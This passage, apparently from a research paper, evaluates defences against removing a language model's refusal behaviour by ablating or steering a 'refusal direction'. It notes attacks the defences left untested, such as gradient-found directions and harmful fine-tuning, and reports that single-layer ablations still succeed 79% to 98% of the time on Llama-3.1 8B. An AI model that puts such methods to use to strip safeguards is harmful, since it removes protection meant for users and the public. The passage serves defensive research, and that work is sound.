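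Both *INSEP* and the decoys work against an attacker who estimates the direction by comparing harmful and harmless activations. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find refusal directions without that comparison, but *INSEP* did not test this attack on the defended model. It also left out harmful fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can still do. Defences built against fine-tuning gave little protection against steering on Llama-3.1 8B. The best of 96 single-layer ablations succeeded against them 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% against the undefended model.
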